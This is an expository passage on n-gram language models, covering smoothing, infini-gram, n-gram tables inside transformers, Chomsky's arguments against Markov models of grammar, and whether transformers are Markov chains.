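| 2 | This shall forbid it should be branded, if renown made it empty. |
| 3 | It cannot be but so. |

The last sentence is perfect English, and its words come straight from *King John*. When a context occurs only once in the corpus, the table lists a single continuation with a probability of 1, so the program has to copy that word. The next context usually occurs only once too, so the program keeps copying until it reaches a run of words that Shakespeare used in more than one place, where it may switch at random to another passage. With more context, such places become rarer and the copied stretches longer, so the grammar and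 sense of the output come largely from Shakespeare.

For this reason, fluent output from a high-order table is poor evidence that the table can predict new text. Such a table would have an excellent perplexity on the plays it came from, because it assigns nearly every word a probability close to 1. It would do much worse on new sentences. After "It cannot be", for example, the Shakespeare table allows only seven next words, though thousands of others could follow in English.

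## Why counting word sequences fails as the context grows

With three words of context, the Shakespeare table does little more than copy the plays, and a larger corpus only postpones the problem. Each extra word of context multiplies the number of possible sequences by the size of the vocabulary, while a corpus can't contain more sequences of a given length than it has tokens. Here is the arithmetic for a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a corpus of ten trillion (10¹³) tokens, roughly the scale of the text behind large language models:

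| Length of sequence | Possible sequences | Largest share the corpus could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 2.5 billion | all of them |
| 3 words | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 8% |
| 4 words | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 625,000 |
| 5 words | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 in 31 billion |

Most of these sequences are nonsense, so their absence does no harm, but there are also far too many sensible ones for the corpus to contain. The language model that Zhong and colleagues ran on Reddit stories needed 3.7 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. At that rate, a single opening has about 13¹², or 23 trillion, likely continuations of twelve tokens. That is more than twice the number of tokens in the corpus, so most sensible contexts of that length never occur in it.

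When a row is empty, the table can't use counts from a similar row instead. In the restaurant data, "food" follows "chinese" 82 times out of 158. If a customer says "Peruvian", and that word isn't in the corpus, an English speaker would still expect "food" to follow. The 82 examples don't affect the table's prediction, though, because it treats "chinese" and "Peruvian" as unrelated symbols. Longer contexts have the same problem. "The dog chased the" and "the dogs chased the" have separate rows, and examples of one don't change the counts for the other.

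### Miller and Chomsky's parameter count

In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky used this kind of arithmetic to argue that people can't be n-gram models. Their example is the sentence "The people who called and wanted to rent your house when you go away ...". The seventeenth word, "are", has to agree with the second, "people", so a model needs at least 15 words of context to include the subject. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁵, or 10⁴⁵, possible contexts. Miller and Chomsky counted one parameter for each, which understates the total, since every context needs a probability for each word that could come next.

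They also considered a child who has less to learn, because the child learns patterns of grammatical categories instead of strings of particular words. If about four categories can follow at any point, there are 4¹⁵, or about 10⁹, patterns of 15 words. They assumed a childhood of 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, so the child would have to learn ten parameters every second, and a reliable estimate of each would require several examples. Even over 18 years, the child would have to learn more than one parameter every second.

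The linguist Kornai, in *Probabilistic Grammars and Languages*, replies that machines don't face this shortage, because they have corpora of more than 10¹⁰ words. That is a good reply for category patterns, since ten trillion tokens would provide an average of 10,000 examples per pattern. But 10⁴⁵ word sequences would still outnumber those tokens by a factor of 10³².

Both of Miller and Chomsky's figures assume that every context has its own parameters, which can be learned only from examples of that exact context. This assumption doesn't hold for a model that shares parameters between contexts. To predict "are" correctly, such a model only has to keep track of the subject being plural, and it can do this with the same parameters whatever words come in between. Neural networks share parameters in this way, using the same ones for every prediction.

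Another example from the same chapter shows why the definition of context matters. Each toss of a coin scores 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the sequence lists the average of each neighbouring pair of scores. Heads, heads, tails, heads, heads gives 1, 0, 0, 1. After a 1, an even run of zeros can end only in another 1, and an odd run can end only in −1. Since a run can be any length, no n-gram model has enough context to get this right every time. An ordinary Markov chain with four states produces the sequence exactly, but its states are pairs of tosses, not runs of the tokens it prints. Chomsky's 1956 argument that no finite-state machine can serve as a grammar of English is a separate objection.

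### Speech recognition and smoothing

N-gram models still became a standard tool in speech recognition. From the 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated recognition as finding the words that most probably produced a recording. This requires the probability that the words would produce those sounds and the probability that someone would say those words. An n-gram model supplies the second probability. "To", "two" and "too" sound the same, but the restaurant customers followed "want" with "to" 608 times out of 927.

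Engineers could estimate an n-gram model automatically from text, without writing grammar rules. The short context also kept the search for the best transcript manageable. If two candidate transcripts end in the same two words, a trigram model gives any continuation the same probability after both, so the program can drop the less likely candidate immediately. The program could also use the recording to make many of the choices that the n-gram model would have got wrong.

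If a pair of words had never occurred in the corpus, the model gave it zero probability, and the speech recogniser would reject any transcript containing it, however clear the recording. Engineers therefore used smoothing, which gives unseen n-grams some probability.

An imaginary corpus can show how the main methods work. It has 1,000 words of text, a vocabulary of 100 words and 500 different word pairs. The word "reading" occurs ten times:

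| Word | Times after "reading" | Times in the corpus | Different words it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| books | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| maps | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| letters | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| glasses | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Kong | 0 | 20 | 1 |

"Reading glasses" is a valid phrase that happens to be missing from the counts. "Reading Kong" is also missing, but with better reason, because "Kong" appears only after "Hong".

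**Add-one smoothing** adds 1 to the count of every word in the vocabulary. The probability of "books" becomes (6 + 1)/(10 + 100), or 0.064, about a tenth of its original value. The 97 words that never followed "reading" together get 88% of the probability, which is far too much.

**Interpolation** takes a weighted average of the predictions from longer and shorter contexts. Suppose the pair counts have a weight of 0.8 and overall word frequency has a weight of 0.2. If "glasses" never follows the previous word in the corpus but makes up 1% of all its words, it gets a probability of 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002. Engineers choose the weights by testing them on text they left out of the counts.

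**Katz backoff** uses the shorter context only for words that never followed the longer one. It reduces the counts of the pairs in the table and gives the freed probability to the missing pairs. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the three counts after "reading" frees 1.5/10, or 0.15. The 97 words that never followed "reading" make up 96% of the corpus, and "glasses" makes up 1%, so "glasses" gets 0.15 × 0.01/0.96, or 0.0016. Katz used a more elaborate rule to decide how much to subtract.

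**Kneser-Ney smoothing** bases a word's probability in the shorter context on how many different words it follows, rather than how often it occurs. Interpolation and Katz backoff both make "reading Kong" twice as likely as "reading glasses", because "Kong" is twice as common as "glasses". But of the 500 different pairs in the corpus, eight end in "glasses" and only one ends in "Kong". The same subtraction of 0.5 frees 0.15 of the probability, so "glasses" gets 0.15 × 8/500, or 0.0024, and "Kong" gets 0.0003. In this version, words that did follow "reading" also receive a share of the freed probability.

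| Method | books | letters | glasses | Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counts | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one | 0.064 | 0.018 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |
| Interpolation | 0.484 | 0.082 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |
| Katz backoff | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.0016 | 0.0031 |
| Kneser-Ney | 0.553 | 0.052 | 0.0024 | 0.0003 |

Smoothing makes n-gram models usable, but it doesn't give them longer contexts. Backoff handles an unfamiliar context by dropping its earliest words, and in Miller and Chomsky's sentence it would drop "people" first. None of these methods uses the similarity between words such as "reading" and "studying".

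### Counting at the scale of the web

In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google counted 5-grams in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens for machine translation. The "large language models" in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, were tables of these counts. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as the largest n-gram table up to then.

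Brants and colleagues simplified backoff for this scale and called their version "stupid backoff". Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) set out the rule in *The COUNT*. If a word has followed the context before, its score is the plain ratio of counts. If not, its score is 0.4 times its score in a context one word shorter. In the imaginary corpus, "books" keeps its 0.6 and "glasses" gets 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.004. The scores of all 100 words total 1.384, so they aren't probabilities, but a translation program can still use them to rank candidate sentences.

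Storage limits the length of the n-grams a table can cover. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and tables for longer n-grams would be larger still. Their system, infini-gram, has no table and instead counts each sequence when the count is needed.

### How infini-gram works

The ∞-gram model uses the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in its corpus. If the whole prompt never occurs, it drops the first token, then the second, and so on until it finds a match. It then predicts the next token from the tokens that followed that match in the corpus. In one large corpus, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times, and "Approach" comes next every time. The "effective n" is the length of the matching context plus one.

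Katz backoff may use a different length of context for each possible next word, so it has to adjust the probabilities to make them add up to 1. The ∞-gram model shortens the context only if the context itself does not appear in the corpus. All possible next tokens therefore share one context, and their probabilities add up to 1 without adjustment, though many of them are still zero.

To count quickly, infini-gram uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "to be or not to be", the list looks like this:

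| Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
| 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

Sorting puts all the occurrences of any phrase next to each other. "To be" takes up the last two rows, so it occurs twice. The program stores only the positions, because it can look up the text in the corpus. To count a phrase, it finds the first and last matching rows by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. Finding each row takes only about 40 halvings, even in a list of 1.4 trillion positions.

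Liu and colleagues built the index for a corpus of that size in about two days on one computer with 128 processor cores. The index and the text together take up 10 terabytes, about a third of the size of the 5-gram table, and cover n-grams of every length. Counting a sequence takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even if it is 1,000 tokens long. The indexes they built cover 5 trillion tokens in total, and an equivalent table would have to list at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams.

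### How well it predicts

For the main test, Liu and colleagues used an index of 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They took 50 held-out documents from each part of the collection and cut each to 1,024 tokens. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The ∞-gram model predicted 47% of tokens correctly, and a 5-gram model built from the same text predicted 29%.

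The median effective n was 7, so at half or more of the positions in ordinary text, the last seven tokens never appeared as a sequence in the 360 billion tokens. Where the effective n was 16 or more, the model was right over 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases such as "born in", and names such as "Trinity College". It was poor at producing the first token of a name, which usually depends on what the text is about.

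Quotations and standard wording probably explain some of the high accuracy on long matches. The researchers removed a document from the index if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences also occurred in the test data. This removes copies of whole test documents, but it can miss a passage that a test document shares with an otherwise different document in the index.

The ∞-gram model has no usable perplexity of its own, because a single token with a probability of zero makes the average of log₂(1/p) infinite. At more than half of the positions, the matching context has only one continuation in the index, so the model assigns every other token a probability of zero. That one continuation is wrong about a quarter of the time, so at least about an eighth of all tokens get a probability of zero.

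Liu and colleagues avoided the zeros by taking a weighted average of the probabilities from the ∞-gram model and from neural language models. Suppose a neural model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.1, and the ∞-gram model has a weight of 0.3. If the ∞-gram model gives that token a probability of 1, the mixture gives it 0.37, and encoding the token takes 1.9 fewer bits than with the neural model alone. If the ∞-gram model gives it zero, the mixture gives it 0.07, and encoding it takes 0.5 more bits. In this example, mixing reduces the average number of bits if the ∞-gram model is right more than about one time in five. The two kinds of model also tend to fail on different tokens. When Llama-2 70B, a neural model from Meta, gave the actual token a very low probability, the ∞-gram model was still right over 20% of the time.

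These are some of the perplexities on the Pile's test set. The last column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 the mixture closed.

| Neural model | Tokens in the index | Alone | Mixed | Distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.6B | 360 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-J 6.7B | 360 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.8 trillion | 5.43 | 4.42 | 23% |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.8 trillion | 4.65 | 3.95 | 19% |

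The GPT and Llama figures cannot be compared with each other because the models divide text into different tokens. Within the Llama family, the smaller model with the index beat the larger one without it. GPT-J improved with the index even though its developers had trained it on the Pile.

The benefit was smaller on text too recent to be in the index. On Wikipedia articles from April to August 2023, simple mixing with Llama-2 13B removed 0% to 6% of the distance, depending on the month. Choosing the weight separately for each token raised this to 3% to 20%. Overlap between the index and the test set may therefore explain part of the larger gains on the Pile.

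Liu and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that mixing can make generated text worse. The ∞-gram model sometimes predicts a completely irrelevant token, which becomes part of the context for later predictions, and the text goes off topic. A perplexity test doesn't reveal this problem because it bases every prediction on the human writer's words.

Infini-gram mini (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a successor to infini-gram, is mainly a tool for searching text. Its index covers 46 terabytes of text but is only 44% as large as that text, because it stores just every 32nd entry of the suffix array and a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the program can work out the rest. This makes searches slower, taking up to 25 seconds for a string of 1,000 characters. Xu and colleagues used the index to look for the questions of 24 popular AI tests in web text and found substantial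 overlap for 12 of them. For SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the overlap reached 40%. A model trained on that web text could do well on such a test by remembering the text.

### N-gram tables inside neural networks

In 2026 several groups put n-gram tables inside neural networks, instead of combining the two at the output. Magnusson and colleagues' system, COUNT, does this with real counts. It looks up the last few tokens in a table of n-grams up to six tokens long and finds the most frequent continuations. A transformer already has a list of numbers for each token it can output. COUNT averages the lists for those continuations, weighted by their stupid-backoff scores, and adds the result to the network's input. The network can then learn when to rely on the table.

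The largest table uses 797 gigabytes of ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on the chips that run the network. In tests on models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, a standard transformer would have needed 46% to 89% more computation to predict text equally well, and 6% to 56% more to do equally well on answers to test questions. COUNT also improved general performance more than mixing at the output did.

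Instead of counts, other systems store a list of numbers for each n-gram, which the network learns during training. The table can't have a row for every possible n-gram, so these systems use hashing to assign n-grams to a fixed number of rows. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical formula, which treats the token numbers as the digits of a single number, divides it by the number of rows and keeps the remainder. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and a table of seven rows, the pairs 3, 7 and 2, 3 become 37 and 23, which both leave a remainder of 2 and so share row 2. A second table with eleven rows puts them in rows 4 and 1. Using several tables of different sizes makes it unlikely that two n-grams will share a row in all of them.

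*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents Engram, a system of this kind built at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek. Engram looks up the last two and the last three tokens, and the network gives the result less weight if it doesn't fit the wider context. The paper compares two mixture-of-experts models, each with 27 billion parameters. Such models use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. The two models used the same amount of computation per token, but one had fewer experts and 5.7 billion of its parameters in n-gram tables.

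The model with the tables scored 60.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 55.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The model without them scored 57.4% and 50.9%. Cheng and colleagues think the tables help because a transformer normally uses its early layers to put together names and set phrases such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". A table can supply these directly, which leaves more layers for other work. In support of this, they found that the fifth layer of the model with tables was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the other model.

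They also switched off the tables in the finished model. It kept only 29% of its original score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but between 81% and 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. This suggests that the model used its tables mainly for stored facts and the rest of the network to interpret a passage. The experiment doesn't show how a model trained without tables would perform, because this network had learned to work with them.

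In smaller experiments with a fixed number of parameters, the best results came from moving 20% to 25% of the spare parameters from experts to tables. Moving many more made predictions worse, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that "memory cannot replace computation". Adding four-token sequences to a table of fixed size gave slightly worse results than using only pairs and triples. They think this is probably because the longer sequences take up space that the more frequent pairs and triples could use.

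*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a larger model with 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in n-gram tables. Enlarging the tables kept improving text prediction, but scores on other tasks levelled off.

Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, measured how much of a transformer such tables can replace, using Polish text printed before 1918. A transformer with 16 million parameters, when given tables and connecting parts with about as many parameters again, predicted text as well as a plain transformer 1.34 times its original size. For transformers with 107 million to 349 million parameters, the figure was 1.16 to 1.20. Larger tables usually improved prediction further, but with diminishing returns. For the transformer with 47 million parameters, each added parameter replaced 0.27 of a transformer parameter when the tables were about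 the transformer's size, but only 0.03 with the largest tables. With those tables, the model had 1.07 billion parameters in total but still predicted the text less well than a plain transformer with 107 million.

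## Chomsky's argument against Markov models of grammar

Smoothing and bigger corpora improve an n-gram model's predictions, but the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1956, in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, that no such improvement would produce a grammar of English. He used "grammar" to mean a device that generates all the sentences of a language and nothing else. He claimed that no machine with a finite number of states can be a grammar of English, and, separately, that n-gram models don't get closer to being one as n grows.

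### Nested sentences and finite memory

A finite-state machine moves between states and prints a word at each move. Each path that leaves the starting state and returns to it produces a sentence. The words that can come next depend only on the current state. An n-gram model is a finite-state machine with one state for each sequence of n−1 words. For this argument, Chomsky ignored the probabilities of the moves and considered only which strings a machine can produce.

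Two words form a dependency if changing the earlier one makes the sentence ungrammatical until the later one changes to match. In "Either Ann calls or we leave", replacing "either" with "if" means that "or" has to become "then". Sentences of this type also fit inside one another. If all the earlier words of several dependencies come before all the later ones, and no two dependencies share a word, Chomsky called the group a dependency set. With two dependencies, there are four possible openings:

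| Opening | Words needed later, in order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| if either | or, then | If either Ann calls or Bob calls, then we leave |
| either if | then, or | Either if Ann calls then Bob calls, or we leave |
| if if | then, then | If if Ann calls then Bob calls, then we leave |
| either either | or, or | Either either Ann calls or Bob calls, or we leave |

A machine needs a different state for each opening. If "if either" and "either if" led to the same state, the machine could follow both with the same words, so it would produce the ungrammatical "Either if Ann calls or Bob calls, then we leave". Since m nested dependencies have 2^m possible openings, they require at least 2^m states. A machine with 1,000 states fails at ten levels of nesting or sooner, because ten levels require at least 1,024 states.

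Every finite machine therefore fails at some depth, but this rules out a finite-state grammar of English only if nesting in English has no limit. Chomsky made that assumption openly and thought an arbitrary limit "would serve no useful purpose". With a limit, a finite-state grammar would exist, since even a list of all the sentences would count as one, but it would be too complex to be of much interest. A grammar with rules that can apply to their own output is far shorter. One rule could allow a sentence to consist of "if", a sentence, "then" and another sentence, and it would work at any depth.

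People quickly reach their limit in understanding nested clauses. "The editor authors the newspaper hired liked laughed" is grammatical. It means that an editor laughed, and that authors hired by the newspaper liked this editor. Kornai, in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, cites experiments from the 1960s with deeper nesting. English speakers reacted the same way to those sentences and to versions with an extra verb, which no grammar of English allows. Kornai concluded that Chomsky had not shown that finite-state machines cannot describe English. He added that the brain is itself a finite-state machine, because it has a finite number of cells, each with a finite number of states.

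Chomsky classed such sentences as grammatical but unacceptable. On this view, a speaker's memory limits don't change the rules of the language, just as the rules of multiplication still hold for numbers too long to multiply in one's head. But then no physical device can handle every sentence the grammar allows. A transformer, for example, can take in only a limited number of tokens. The argument therefore applies to every physical device, not just to n-gram models.

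### A pattern that defeats every n-gram model

Another of Chomsky's examples does single them out. It is a machine with only three states:

| State | Prints | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a | 1 |
| Start | c | 2 |
| 1 | b | 1 |
| 1 | a | Start |
| 2 | b | 2 |
| 2 | c | Start |

The machine produces strings such as aa, aba, abbba and cbbbc, but never abbbc. The last letter always matches the first, however many b's come between them. A model with three letters of context has the same context, bbb, after abbb and cbbb, so it must give the same probabilities for the next letter. If both openings are equally common, half of the strings it generates with three or more b's will end in the wrong letter. As with Miller and Chomsky's coin tosses, a model with a longer context still makes these errors, but only in longer strings. The machine avoids them because its state depends on the first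 letter.

English has similar patterns. The computer scientist Peter Norvig gives the example "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around in any way with electrical equipment" in his essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. If "I" replaces "she", "fiddles" has to become "fiddle", however many "evers" come between them. A trigram model already fails with two. Kornai uses questions such as "Which problems did your professor say she thought you thought were unsolvable?", where changing "problems" to "problem" would require changing "were" to "was". These sentences are much easier to understand than deeply nested ones, so the case against n-gram models doesn't depend on sentences that nobody can follow. Norvig accepts this criticism of Markov chains of words, but points out that it doesn't apply to probabilistic models in general. A model with a suitable hidden state can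 handle the "ever" sentences.

### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky agreed that the output of n-gram models looks more like English as n grows. He explained that longer runs of words are increasingly likely to come straight from the corpus, which is what happened with the Shakespeare table. But he denied that this brings the models any closer to grammar, and compared two strings:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
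2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" makes sense, and Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no two neighbouring words in the first had ever occurred together. The second is just as unfamiliar. Yet English speakers read the first aloud with the intonation of an ordinary sentence, and the second like a list, with a falling intonation on each word. Chomsky concluded that no order of approximation could distinguish them. As n grows, he argued, an n-gram model would exclude more and more grammatical but improbable sentences, while still allowing vast numbers of ungrammatical strings. Shannon's second-order word sample, for example, includes the ungrammatical string "the head and in frontal attack on an", although each pair of neighbouring words came from a book.

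Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that this argument tacitly assumes that a model must give zero probability to anything missing from its corpus. Models that use plain counts do this, but models that use smoothed counts don't, and an early smoothing method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good had appeared in 1953.

Pereira tested the two strings on a model with 16 hidden classes of words. To predict the next word, the model first uses the previous word to give each class a probability, and then uses the class to give each word a probability:

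P(next word | previous word) = Σ P(class | previous word) × P(next word | class)

The sum runs over all 16 classes. Suppose that after "green", a class consisting mostly of nouns has a probability of 0.5, and that "ideas" has a probability of 0.001 within that class. "Ideas" then has a probability of at least 0.0005 after "green", even if the corpus never contains "green ideas". The training text doesn't label which words are nouns. Training adjusts both sets of probabilities to fit the text, and words that occur in similar places tend to end up in the same classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the model needs about 1.6 million probabilities, compared with 2.5 billion for a full table of pairs.

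After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model assigned the grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal. The model is an order-1 Markov model because it uses only one word of context, so this result shows that Chomsky was wrong to claim that no such model could distinguish the two.

Newspapers might have quoted Chomsky's famous sentence, so Norvig repeated the test with books published from 1800 to 1954. Using a cruder model with simple smoothing and no word classes, he found that the grammatical string was still about 10,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. He also found that every pair of neighbouring words had occurred before. Kornai's *The counterrevolutionary* gives examples: "colorless green" in a mining journal from 1887, "ideas sleep" in a book from 1868 and "sleep furiously" in one from 1932.

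Kornai's main criticism is that Chomsky confused a string's probability with its frequency in a corpus, which is only a finite sample. He also thinks Chomsky came "within an inch" of inventing models with hidden word classes. Chomsky knew that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was grammatical, and its sequence of word classes (adjective, adjective, noun, verb, adverb) is common even though the words rarely occur together.

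### Probability is still not grammaticality

Chomsky's defenders can drop this example and still keep his distinction between probability and grammaticality. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, accept that the original comparison fails, reporting that a trigram model makes the grammatical string about 38 times as probable as the reversed one. They then tested all 120 orders of the five words. For each of the 7,140 pairs of orders, they asked four people which order was more acceptable, then turned the answers into ratings with the Elo system used in chess. Three orders scored higher than Chomsky's original, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

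Scores from a trigram model, corrected for sentence length and word frequency, explained 10% of the variation in these ratings. Scores from a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads one word at a time, explained 20%. Sprouse and colleagues also tested 230 types of sentence from a syntax textbook. The textbook's division into grammatical and ungrammatical sentences explained 75% of the variation in people's ratings. The models' scores, divided into two groups at the most favourable point, explained only 26% to 29%. The comparison favours the textbook because its author designed its theory to fit these examples. Both models were also small by current standards, with a training corpus of 100 million words.

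Better models would not remove the distinction, because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as its length or choice of words. Abney (1995) notes that in an infinite language, probability must eventually fall as sentences get longer, though a very long sentence can be perfectly good. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, illustrate the effect of word choice by comparing "Snails died the old" with "The ancient crustaceans expired". GPT-2, an early transformer, gives the ungrammatical string a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical one about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable.

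*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains such cases by separating the probability of a message from the probability of expressing it correctly. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand expresses a common message, one in a million expresses a rare message, and people make a particular grammatical mistake one time in a hundred. The common message with the mistake then occurs once in 100,000 sentences, about ten times as often as the rare message without it. A model that predicted people's sentences perfectly would therefore assign the ungrammatical string a higher probability.

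Researchers can largely cancel out the effect of the message by using minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only one grammatical detail. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from different pairs, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%), even after corrections for length and word frequency.

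Chomsky predicted that if strings were ranked by how closely they approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout" the list. Hu and colleagues show that this remains largely true of neural models. But if their account is right, it would be true of any accurate model of what people write, so the scattering isn't evidence that a model has failed to learn grammar.

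Evelina Leivada and other critics reply that people can judge a single sentence without seeing a matching one, so a model that needs the comparison is already unlike a person. Asking a model directly for its judgment raises a different problem, because answering requires understanding the question as well as knowing the grammar. Hu and colleagues point out that a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" couldn't answer, however well it had learned the language. According to *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the probabilities of models trained only to predict text reflect grammaticality, but these models seem unable to give explicit judgments.

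Minimal pairs can also show whether a model does more than an n-gram table. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet", and researchers can add words between the noun and the verb until they are too far apart for any particular n-gram model. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in all but a few cases. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time. But a simple n-gram model does fairly well on some parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of minimal pairs, so a high score there doesn't always show that a model has learned grammatical structure.

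### The dispute over language models

Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared with replies, many of them critical. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call large language models "useless for linguistics". They describe the models as probabilistic models of strings of words and trace the approach back to Markov's 1913 count of vowels and consonants. In their view, the human mind works completely differently, by building hierarchical structures that determine meaning.

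Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call this kind of argument the "String Statistics Strawman" in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a response to the commentaries. They accept that language models learn from strings and output probabilities, but deny that this limits the models to representing strings. Children learn to speak from sounds, and nobody concludes from this that children can represent only patterns of sound.

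One of their examples is a task in which networks learn to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "The newt that can swim is hungry" is "Is the newt that can swim hungry?" A rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would give "Can the newt that swim is hungry?" In 2018, researchers found that recurrent networks learned a rule of this kind, based on word order. In 2025, another group trained models on the same data with a different objective, and these models learned the rule based on sentence structure. Learning from strings can therefore lead to either kind of rule, and only experiments can show which one a particular model has learned.

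Bolhuis and colleagues also raise an objection that doesn't depend on the comparison with Markov models. No human language has rules that depend only on counting words, such as placing "not" after the third word of every sentence. The critics cite brain-imaging experiments in which people processed such "impossible" rules differently from normal ones. If a language model learns impossible languages as easily as human ones, it can't explain why human languages have the form they do, however good its English is.

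The evidence on this is mixed. A 2024 study by Futrell, Mahowald and others found that models learned English better than impossible versions of it. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the models did worst on randomly shuffled words, which have no structure and so aren't a language, and that the differences for the other versions were small or absent. They also cite two studies in which models did about as well on reversed English as on normal English. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a long text has the same entropy per token in both directions, so a perfect predictor of English would also score equally well on both. How quickly a model learns each version is more relevant to the objection than its final score.

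Other critics accept more of the models' success but doubt that it explains much about people. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that the models explain the character of human languages and how children acquire them less well than formal linguistic theory does. Resnik, in *Are language models models?*, thinks they are good candidates for tools but that calling them cognitive models overstates the case. By contrast, Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that they implement genuine theories of language and that their success undermines nearly every strong claim that language is innate.

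Futrell and Mahowald take a position between these. They still consider linguistic theory the best account of what speakers know about their language, and they don't think language models replace it. They also don't claim that the models always analyse sentences as people do. But they think many of the objections reflect limits of current research, which relies heavily on very large models and English text. They recommend studying models that learn from amounts of data closer to what a child hears, from speech as well as writing, and in many more languages.

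## Whether a transformer is itself a Markov chain

Bolhuis and colleagues trace large language models back to Markov's count of vowels and consonants. A transformer that generates text is itself a Markov chain in the strict mathematical sense.

### From windows to states

A transformer's context window is the largest number of tokens, K, that it can take in at once. The argument has four steps:

1. The model calculates the next-token probabilities from its parameters and the tokens in the window.
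2. The parameters don't change while the model generates text, so the same window always gives the same probabilities.
3. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, using a random number that has nothing to do with earlier draws.
4. It adds the token to the end of the window and, if the window was already full, drops the first one.

The next window therefore depends only on the current window and chance. If the tokens are 0 and 1 and K is 3, the window 011 can only become 110 or 111. *Transformers as Markov processes*, an essay for philosophers that checks the argument, notes that the chain has order 1 if its states are windows and order K if they are single tokens.

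For this reason, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) calls today's models "finite-order Markov models" in the online notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the same proof. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) does too, and also counts the windows that aren't full yet. Its version covers any model with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed window. This excludes recurrent networks, which pass a list of numbers from each token to the next, so there is no fixed limit on how far back an influence can reach.

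The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a transformer small enough to show the whole chain, in a 2023 notebook that ArthurChiao (2023) translated into Chinese. It has two tokens and a window of three, so there are eight full windows. Karpathy trained it briefly on the sequence 111101111011110, which supplies twelve examples of a window and the token after it:

| Window | Times in the examples | Share followed by 1 | Model's probability of 1, untrained | Model's probability of 1, trained |
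|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 | 100% | 55% | 79% |
| 111 | 6 | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 000 | 0 | no data | 50% | 73% |

A count table would have nothing in the row for 000. The transformer's probability for that row changed from 50% to 73%, although no training example contained the window, because training on the other windows changed parameters that all eight share. There is no correct value to compare the 73% with, so the change shows only that the model assigns some definite probability to a window it was never trained on.

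### The size of the table

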